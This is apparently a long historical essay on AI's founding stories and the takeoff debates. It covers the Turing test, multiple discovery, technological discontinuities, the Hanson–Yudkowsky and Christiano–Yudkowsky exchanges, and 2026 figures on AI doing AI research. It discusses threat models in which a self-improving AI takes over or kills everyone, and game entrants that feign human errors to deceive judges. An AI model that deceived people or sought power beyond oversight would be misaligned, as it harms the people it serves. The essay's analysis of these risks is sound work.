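Turing called his proposal a game, and Whitby points out that commentators renamed it a test. The new name suggested that the paper had defined intelligence by a procedure for detecting it. Whitby thinks the paper inspired researchers until 1966, distracted them until 1973, and then distracted mainly philosophers until 1990. He admits these dates are somewhat arbitrary. He took the first two from publications on ELIZA and PARRY, early programs that imitated a psychotherapist and a paranoid patient, and the last from a conference.

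John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two of the Dartmouth organisers, were never fully persuaded by Turing's test. In their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), they objected that someone could in principle design a machine with a stored reply to every possible input, which would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in any ordinary sense.

Hayes and Ford nevertheless call the 1950 paper the field's "philosophical charter", which is Malinowski's word for the same kind of use. They quote a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg that defines AI as the enterprise of building a symbol system that can reliably pass the Turing test. They make several objections to such a goal:

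- The judge succeeds by finding a difference, so a machine's success may only mean that the judge asked poor questions.
- The test cannot measure partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he writes will almost always lose.
- A machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. One winner of the Loebner competition, a public version of the test, made deliberate typing errors and corrected them at human speed.
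- Judges change their minds about what is human. Some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

*Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) makes a similar complaint, asking whether anyone really needs computers that misspell words or add numbers incorrectly.

Whitby expected that no machine would ever succeed at the game, partly because nobody would have much use for one that did, but that forecast has failed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report five-minute conversations in which judges compared a person with a machine. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a particular human persona, but only 36 per cent of the time when it didn't. Because the underlying model was the same in both cases, the drop supports Hayes and Ford's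 view that the game rewards impersonation.

The test's influence on research is harder to establish. The paper came before the field, so it could have influenced it. But people wanted to make artificial humans long before 1950, and Hayes and Ford themselves mention Pygmalion, the Golem and Frankenstein. Russell and Norvig observe that AI researchers have devoted little effort to passing the test. Whitby answers that its influence works at a "subconscious or subcultural level", a claim that almost no evidence could contradict.

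There is better evidence that the Turing test influenced how outsiders judged results. Hayes and Ford quote a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* by Frederick Allen, who called traditional AI a backwater, partly because nobody had designed a program that could converse convincingly on a single subject. Allen was judging the field by Turing's test, or something very like it, when AI techniques were already used in cameras, copiers and cars.

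### Inventors who arrive together

While Forman, Bullynck and their colleagues question individual stories, other scholars have asked whether inventions need particular inventors. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that inventions depend heavily on existing knowledge, so somebody will probably combine the parts once they are available.

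In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist of science Robert Merton (1961) argued that several researchers normally make a discovery independently, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers stopped work when they heard the news. He still thought genius mattered, because a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, each of whom would have found some of the same things. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with about 30 other scientists altogether.

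Derek de Solla Price offered a less dramatic explanation of multiple discoveries in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each reaching for one apple at random. The share of apples that exactly *n* hands reach for is about 1/(*e* × *n*!), where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Price compared the result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber had studied.

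| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

Price's model fits the data well for two, three and four discoverers, although he could choose the numbers of apples and pickers. If the model is roughly right, multiple discoveries are common even though no particular discovery is inevitable. More than a third of the apples are never picked, and another third have only one picker. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore good evidence that the surroundings matter, since the apples have to be ripe, but it does not show that somebody else would always have made the same discovery.

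The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the argument to patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the telephone, the light bulb and the aeroplane, and concluded that several people or teams usually reach the same invention at about the same time. If so, patents often reward inventions the public would soon have had anyway. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had misread several of these histories and treated different inventions as the same.

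Their disagreement depends partly on how precisely we describe an invention. Many people made electric lamps before Edison, but far fewer made one with a thin, high-resistance filament that suited a citywide supply. The same problem applies to the early versions of backpropagation in control theory. In aviation, several people flew within a few years of the Wrights, but Chanute had described the brothers' gliders to a Paris audience in 1903, so the later French designs were not fully independent.

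Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, attributes innovation to a "collective brain", the networks through which people learn from one another. He argues that Wallace would have given us the theory of evolution even if Darwin had never been born, and that the AI boom would have had other leaders without Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. His examples are better evidence of shared inheritance than of collaboration. Newton and Leibniz both drew on centuries of algebra, but by Muthukrishna's own account they did not work together on calculus. The article is also partly a sales pitch, since it recommends a product from a company he advises.

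*Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (Technology and Society, 2025) argues that they do, whether as charismatic leaders, entrepreneurs or members of strong-willed teams. It questions whether Steve Jobs of Apple was replaceable. But much of its evidence concerns reputation. For example, it quotes the physicist Isidor Rabi on how strangers asked Robert Oppenheimer for his autograph in restaurants, but Oppenheimer's fame doesn't show that the atomic bomb depended on him. The section on teams is more convincing, because projects as large as the Apollo programme needed many people, but this counts against the idea of the lone genius.

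The transatlantic telegraph is a better case for the individual. A working cable laid in 1858 failed within weeks, and replacing it took eight years, mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all the attempts, put in his own money and kept founding companies to try again. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, thinks he may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years. He contributed persistence and fundraising, but the idea of an undersea cable was not his alone.

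### How often progress jumps

Grace was summarising AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The research group undertook the study to judge whether AI is likely to advance in sudden jumps. The researchers collected suggestions of abrupt progress, chose measures for which they could find historical data, and extended each earlier trend to see how many years ahead of it a new development came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the development is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything over 10 years as a discontinuity and anything over 100 as a large one. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

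They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than 10 years, 15 had one of more than 100, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all the large, robust jumps. Some of the most famous advances barely registered:

| Development | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
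| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25, uncertain |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | Under 10 |
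| AlexNet, 2012 | Images labelled incorrectly | Under 10 |

The finding that AlexNet was not a 10-year jump in progress is less informative than it looks, because the contest had run for only two years before. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent, or 2.4 points in a year. At that rate, a jump of more than 10 years would have required a fall of more than 26 points in 2012, so even a program that made no errors would not have counted. The researchers also found no such jump using the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which do not have this limit, but they had the same two earlier data points to work from.

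The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. If ships had been growing at a steady exponential rate, the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the growth rate of warships had been rising, and a curve that allows for this puts the ship 11 to 13 years ahead.

The researchers also picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32 per cent, the share with a large, robust jump, as a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a looser method and judges that 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent, had plausibly seen a big discontinuity. Grace expects many small errors in her group's data but would be surprised if the list of ten events changed by more than three.

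Gradual improvements can produce a sudden jump in performance. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed this in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of small improvements appeared in the record all at once. Their flight can accurately be described as both a breakthrough in crossing the Atlantic and the result of cumulative progress in aeroplanes.

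In a later essay on the same material, AI Impacts also found that the first version of a major technology is usually very poor, and that less famous advances often come shortly before the celebrated one. For example, the first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing, and other intense light sources preceded the laser. AI Impacts used a biased sample and estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's generalisations is mostly wrong. If less famous advances do often come first, founding stories will regularly give too much credit to the event people remember.

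### Where AI differs

AI's founding stories resemble those of other technical fields in many ways. Like people in aviation, crystallography and computing, AI researchers have credited too few people, compressed long periods into single events and identified some of their intellectual predecessors only in retrospect.

AI's founders were less typical in naming their goal before anyone understood what reaching it would involve. Crystallographers named their field after a method that already worked, and computer scientists named theirs when computers were already running. Aviators also set out to fly before they knew how, but they could recognise flight and measure lift in pounds. AI researchers have had no comparable measure of intelligence. Hayes and Ford observe that people define AI by the source of its inspiration rather than by its methods.

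A founding story influences AI more than crystallography because people who lack an agreed definition of intelligence can take one from the workshop, theorem prover or conversation they regard as the field's beginning. Correcting the story may then change what they think the field is about.

Unlike aviators, who did not think of themselves as naturally good at flying, the founders of AI were also trying to reproduce a quality for which other people admired them. Hayes and Ford complain that Turing's standard was the skill of educated, middle-class English people like himself at arguing in a party game. Researchers on human intelligence have also been tempted to take people like themselves as the standard. Francis Galton, who pioneered the subject, argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that eminence runs in families, and his examples included the family of his cousin Charles Darwin.

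An aviator lost nothing by admitting that birds flew better than he did, but a mathematician who decides that proving theorems is a small part of intelligence lowers the value of his own talent. This conflict of interest is a reason to check his definition of intelligence, but it doesn't prove the definition wrong. Some founders of AI played down their own skills anyway. Minsky, a mathematician by training, came to think that a small child's everyday abilities are harder to explain than an expert's skills.

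## Single breakthrough or many small steps in the dispute over AI takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. They disagree about how long it would take and whether one developer would end up far ahead of the rest. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so they argue largely from past examples, repeatedly citing the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb, AlphaGo and the evolution of the human brain. Those who think progress comes from single breakthroughs tend to expect a sudden takeoff by one project, while those who think it comes from many small steps tend to expect years of visible change across the industry.

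### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the classic case for a sudden takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His own note on the paper, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, traces it to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. AI had hardly any history to tell stories about at the time, so a founding narrative is unlikely to have given him the idea. The argument has five steps:

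1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

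The definition does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, because a machine that beats everyone at each activity is ahead however the activities are weighted. The third step is also fairly safe. If the machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their design, provided a better one is possible.

In the fourth step, Good starts to write as if intelligence were a single quantity that rises with each generation of machines. An explosion requires every new machine to be better than the last at designing its successor, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. But a machine could be better at chemistry or chess without being better at designing machines.

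He also compares one machine with one person. Thousands of people design a modern computer chip, using tools that thousands of others have made, so a machine could outdo the cleverest engineer and still be less capable than the whole industry. Its owner could run many copies, but the speed of progress would then depend on how much each extra copy adds.

Good expected the builders to need a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how the brain represents meaning. Today's systems were built without such a theory. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and he did not present the intelligence explosion mainly as a threat.

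### Feedback and the size of a lead

A simple growth model makes the fourth step more precise. If *I* is a machine's ability and the machine works on improving itself, then

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*r*

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how much the machine's present ability helps with the next improvement. When *r* is 1, a machine that is twice as able improves twice as fast. When *r* is below 1, doubling its ability less than doubles its speed of improvement, and when *r* is above 1, it more than doubles it. With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.5 a year, the model gives these results:

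| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | No limit |

In the last column, ability grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches. A real machine would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments first, but growth could be extremely fast until then. Good's first three steps are compatible with every column, since each machine in the model produces a better one. When he wrote "unquestionably", he assumed a value of *r* that he did not argue for. The columns are also hard to tell apart after one year, so early measurements of progress are weak evidence of which one describes AI.

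Whether one developer gets far ahead also depends on how many separate discoveries ability requires. Suppose two laboratories are both trying to make their systems ten times as able. Each has a 50 per cent chance of finding any given improvement within a year, independently of the other.

If two laboratories start level and seek a tenfold gain in ability, each might independently have a 50 per cent chance of finding any given improvement within a year. If one insight supplies the whole gain, there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one laboratory will have found it by the end of the year, and that laboratory will be ten times ahead. If the gain comes from 100 equal improvements, each multiplies ability by 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. Each laboratory will find about 50 of them, and their totals will typically differ by about seven, which puts the leader about 17 per cent ahead (10^(7/100)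 ≈ 1.17). Copying would reduce this lead further.

But feedback can enlarge a small lead. If the two laboratories start with abilities of 1.17 and 1 and grow as in the model, the lead falls to 8 per cent after four years when *r* is 0.5 and stays at 17 per cent when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1.5, the leader's ability becomes infinite after about 3.7 years, while its rival's is about 175. Someone can therefore accept that progress consists of many small steps and still expect one project to pull far ahead of the others.

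### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about both the feedback and the lead in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky use "foom" to mean an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to develop tools that improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, such bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the world's economic growth no more than three times in human history.

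Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood a coming technology so early or in such detail. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed this, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

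Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's project lacked strong enough feedback. He argued that human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not because competitors differ in how quickly they can use what they produce to improve further. A computer mouse makes programmers faster, but it doesn't change their brains. This is a good reply to the use of Engelbart as an example, but it leaves open whether an AI's feedback would be strong enough.

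Yudkowsky's main example was the first molecule that copied itself. For billions of years before it appeared, a star that burned longer than others did nothing to make later stars burn longer. The molecule's copies contained occasional errors, some of which made better copiers, and those copiers produced further variations, so the search for better designs began to build on its own results. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends, because predicting it required understanding the new mechanism. He applied the same reasoning to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The trend depends on human engineers thinking at human speed, so it is a poor guide to what happens if much faster minds take over the engineering.

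The example of the replicator shows that a new mechanism can break every earlier trend. It is weaker evidence that such a change happens quickly, because life on Earth stayed single-celled for most of its history.

Hanson also argued from deep history, listing four moments when growth sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Hanson's view as one of gradual progress in which each technology leads to the next, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. That is a fair account of the mechanism, but Hanson still forecast very rapid growth.

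Hanson mainly doubted that one project would win everything. The first form of life eliminated all its competitors, but farming and industry left many more survivors, which he attributed mostly to information leaking between competitors. He also listed "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, as one cause of large leads.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. He thought they both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and agreed that programming it directly would take "a few big and lots of little insights", so their dispute was about the proportion of big insights to little ones. Events have not closely followed either man's picture. Hanson guessed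 that engineers would first copy human brains into software, but the most capable systems so far are networks that companies trained on huge amounts of text, at a cost no small team could afford.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

By 2021 Yudkowsky believed that progress had been even less gradual than he had predicted. He cited AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In autumn 2021 he debated takeoff online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

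In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world's economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent or so, so even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the economy before any system could take it over. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

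They drew opposite lessons from the same examples:

| Example | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| The Wright brothers' aeroplane | Earlier prototypes did not fly a little more slowly, they did not fly | It mattered little until years of further work had made it much better |
| The nuclear chain reaction and the bomb | A small change across a threshold produces an enormous effect | The bomb is the extreme case, and it still took years and tens of billions of dollars |
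| AlphaGo | A modest amount of new technology broke the trend | A large laboratory entered a contest in which others had invested little |
| Chimpanzees and humans | A small change to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceships | Evolution was not selecting for useful technology, but AI developers are |

The nuclear example illustrates a threshold most clearly. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces *k* new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if *k* is 0.999 but grow to about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could have a similar threshold, so a developer making steady technical progress could still be surprised by the result.

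Christiano accepted that feedback could become explosive. In the most extreme scenario he found plausible, human researchers double AI's output once a year for several years. AI then takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, so that all the remaining doublings together take only one year. In the growth model, this happens when *r* is 2, which is more explosive than any column in the table. He called this scenario unlikely but coherent. His gradualism was mostly a claim about the years before AI takes over its own research.

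Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, helped Christiano and Yudkowsky narrow their disagreement. Both accepted that an AI able to take off in two hours would follow one that could have done it in two years. Christiano thought years would pass between the two systems, but Yudkowsky was not convinced the gap would be that long. Historical examples are only weak evidence on that question, since no earlier technology took over its own development.

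In their exchange about Go, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points of Elo, a rating of playing strength, each year. By DeepMind's figures, its strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years' worth of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had first guessed five or six years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware and for a tendency of self-play to exaggerate differences, he settled on about ten years and admitted that this was a lot bigger than he had said. He attributed the jump to a well-funded team replacing one-person projects. This explanation implies that such jumps should become rarer as companies spend more on AI, so later evidence can test it.

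Yudkowsky argued that brain size could not explain human intelligence. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have carried big brains with little extra burden. If size alone brought steady benefits, he reasoned, evolution should have produced large, intelligent animals long ago, so our ancestors must have acquired better ways of using a brain. Christiano answered that primates' brains, like birds', had been growing faster and faster well before humans appeared. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument supported an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not specifically between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require one there, an important concession because the comparison with chimpanzees was his main evidence that a small change can bring an enormous gain in ability.

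The investor Jaan Tallinn offered another gradualist reading, in which human brains merely became good enough for culture to accumulate, and accumulated culture then made spaceships possible. If so, the apparent breakthrough in the brain was the start of a long cumulative process.

### Whether important secrets stay hidden

The participants borrowed the term "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, using it to mean an important fact that gives an advantage to the few people who know it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers had one. Christiano thought they knew a few useful things about engineering that others had not bothered to find because early aeroplanes were worth so little. More generally, he held that useful technology takes a lot of work, and that more people search where the rewards are larger. A secret that could transform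 AI would therefore be hard to keep in an industry full of people looking for it.

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but not that they take $100 billion or that earlier projects can always do part of the job. He thought that core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people once they have about 50. He also argued that a leading AI project might have no close rivals, since some people have none among billions. He said that Apple could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as Steve Jobs to succeed him, and that his own attempts to train others to do his work had failed.

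The story about Jobs was weak evidence, because Yudkowsky knew of Apple's search only from an acquaintance. Carl Shulman, who had also contributed to the 2008 debate, gave a better answer. He argued that data on income, market share and innovation give reason to expect a few extreme individuals like Jobs, but also suggest that a technology's leaders are usually months to a few years ahead of their followers. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy added that many start-ups have plausible stories about revolutionary secrets. As far as he knew, none of Thiel's own investments in physical technology had come close to its original vision.

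Bensinger objected to using such track records at all. Someone in 1800 who heard that a new kind of physics would make city-destroying bombs possible could not have estimated their power from the history of ships and buildings. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that new physics would be a good reason to set aside the usual rate of sudden jumps, but he saw nothing comparable in AI and started from a chance of about 5 per cent. A reader pointed to the much higher rate in the survey of 50 technologies. Shah found that rate reasonable, but replied that it includes jumps at any point in a technology's history, while a sudden takeoff requires one near human-level ability.

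Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used a founding story to summarise the argument. As he described Christiano's position, AlexNet was AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the field was now in the long period of improvement that had turned the first aeroplane into a useful one. Yudkowsky thought researchers still lacked large insights, so the comparable event was in the future. The participants agreed about what AlexNet had achieved in 2012 but disagreed about whether general intelligence would come from improving that kind of system, which choosing AlexNet as the beginning assumes.

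Christiano also made predictions that people can now check. He expected programming assistants to be poor at first, then slightly better, and eventually to speed up programming greatly. That prediction has held up well. He also expected Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, to lose ground to other AI-related companies as competitors eroded its lead. Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so he overestimated the effect of competition in that case. Yudkowsky declined to predict a particular path for programming assistants and said that neither stagnation nor a leap would surprise him much, so their actual progress could do little to confirm or refute his view.

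Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but still worries about AI. A gradual takeoff can end badly if people hand over control one profitable step at a time. In the debate, he called the danger of AI with the wrong goals almost independent of takeoff speed, although he thought that preparing early is more useful if takeoff is fast. His 2023 post *My views on "doom"* gives a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

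### Objections to a single scale of intelligence

Both sides of the 2021 debate often spoke as if AI systems could be more or less intelligent overall, an assumption the AI researcher François Chollet had already rejected in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always specialised for certain problems and develops in a particular body, environment and culture. In his view, exceptional people rarely achieve exceptional things without favourable circumstances, and most of our problem-solving ability lies in tools, books and institutions rather than in our brains. He adds that science already improves itself, yet its progress has been roughly steady even though its resources have grown enormously.

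Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law is a partial answer. Scientists have improved their tools, but human brains have stayed about the same, so we cannot learn from the history of science what happens when researchers improve too. Chollet could reply that a cleverer researcher still has to wait for experiments. This wait is a serious constraint in biology but a smaller one in parts of AI research where experiments run on computers.

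In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises a related assumption, that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. The history of chess programs supports her argument. Her objection is weaker for language models, because a single model can now write programs, solve mathematical problems and translate text.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested how an intelligence explosion could occur without a single scale of general intelligence. It is enough that some ability, most obviously skill at AI research, helps a system design successors with more of that ability, and that other important abilities increase with it. This preserves the structure of Good's argument, but whether skill at AI research carries over to politics, engineering or war remains open.

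*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by another philosopher, David Thorstad, focuses on the rate of growth and argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, it cites economists who calculated that keeping up Moore's law had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the model, this suggests that *r* may be below 1. Defenders of the explosion can answer that a company with one AI system that does good research can run thousands of copies. The copies would have to increase research effort faster than the problems get harder, and historical data on human researchers cannot show whether they would.

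### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that its effects may be large, but they distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think these delays will give people time to keep control.

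Yudkowsky had also expected adoption to be slow. He told Christiano that regulation would keep AI from building houses or speeding up the sale of medicines, so the economy would show little sign of what was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor find slow adoption reassuring, but Yudkowsky thought it would remove the warning that a gradual takeoff would otherwise give.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that people were already adopting language models unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers to decide. In *AI 2027*, the decisive acceleration happens inside an AI company that uses its systems to do its own research, so it does not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence about how soon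 most workplaces will change, but weak evidence about how fast AI companies can improve their own products.

Later in 2025, members of the two groups published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree, largely about whether AI that capable will arrive soon.

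### Measured progress in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. It reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026, another Epoch analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and then stayed roughly steady.

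The steady rate favours the cumulative account, but the change of pace in 2024 gives the breakthrough account some support. That change came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, so one new approach may have had a large effect. The index shows no sign of the ever-faster growth in the model's last column. But a point on the index is not a natural unit of ability, and companies were spending much more each year, so the trend does not directly measure feedback.

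Epoch's index can summarise many tests in one number because systems that do well on one tend to do well on the others. This counts somewhat against Mitchell's and Chollet's objection to a single scale, though the tests mostly cover work that people can do at a computer.

Anthropic has published figures on how much AI contributes to the company's research. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures need independent checks because Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models for the September ratings.

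If these figures are roughly right, they support Christiano on one point. He had predicted that AI would gradually take over AI research before any intelligence explosion, whereas Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of this research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. But the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took only six months, so the gradual period could be short.

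The share of research work an AI does is different from how much it speeds research up. If an AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 35 per cent faster. At 80 per cent it would be five times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Steady automation could therefore make little difference to the pace of research for years and a very large difference near the end, without any single breakthrough.

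## Pioneers as witnesses about danger, from Rutherford to Hinton

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous advanced AI will be, so journalists and governments ask the people they regard as its founders. Writers who worry about AI often use a story from physics to explain why a founder's reassurance is worth little. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture in a London newspaper and was irritated by it. As he crossed Southampton Row, he realized it might be done through a growing chain reaction, using an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

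### What Szilard foresaw

The outline of the story is true, though Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the idea may have come a few days later and that Szilard may at first have imagined a steady chain reaction instead of a growing one. Rutherford's dismissal was about the experiments of his day, which used far more energy than they released, and he was right about those. Ord also mentions some evidence that Rutherford privately thought atomic weapons were possible and spoke partly to discourage people from trying to build them.

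Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. His 1934 patent application relied mainly on reactions between beryllium and carbon, which would not have worked, and a physicist who read it then could reasonably have put it aside. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium that year without realising it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this in 1938. That December, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that the uranium was breaking apart.

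According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the years before Hahn's discovery. Once the news was public, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard's real advantage was that he had by then spent five years thinking about what a chain reaction would mean.

He used it to ask physicists outside Germany to stop publishing. Fermi wanted to publish but gave in when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Joliot-Curie refused, and on 22 April 1939 his team reported in *Nature* that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a weapons project. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that physicists' self-censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly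 complete.

The physicists did keep some important results secret, including Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. It is unclear whether Fermi's silence made much difference.

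Grace, who summarised the study of sudden jumps in technology, also investigated whether Szilard had reduced the danger. She did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military, and that nobody is sure which Szilard intended. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, but that project fell far behind for other reasons. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have been why the American programme later accelerated. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

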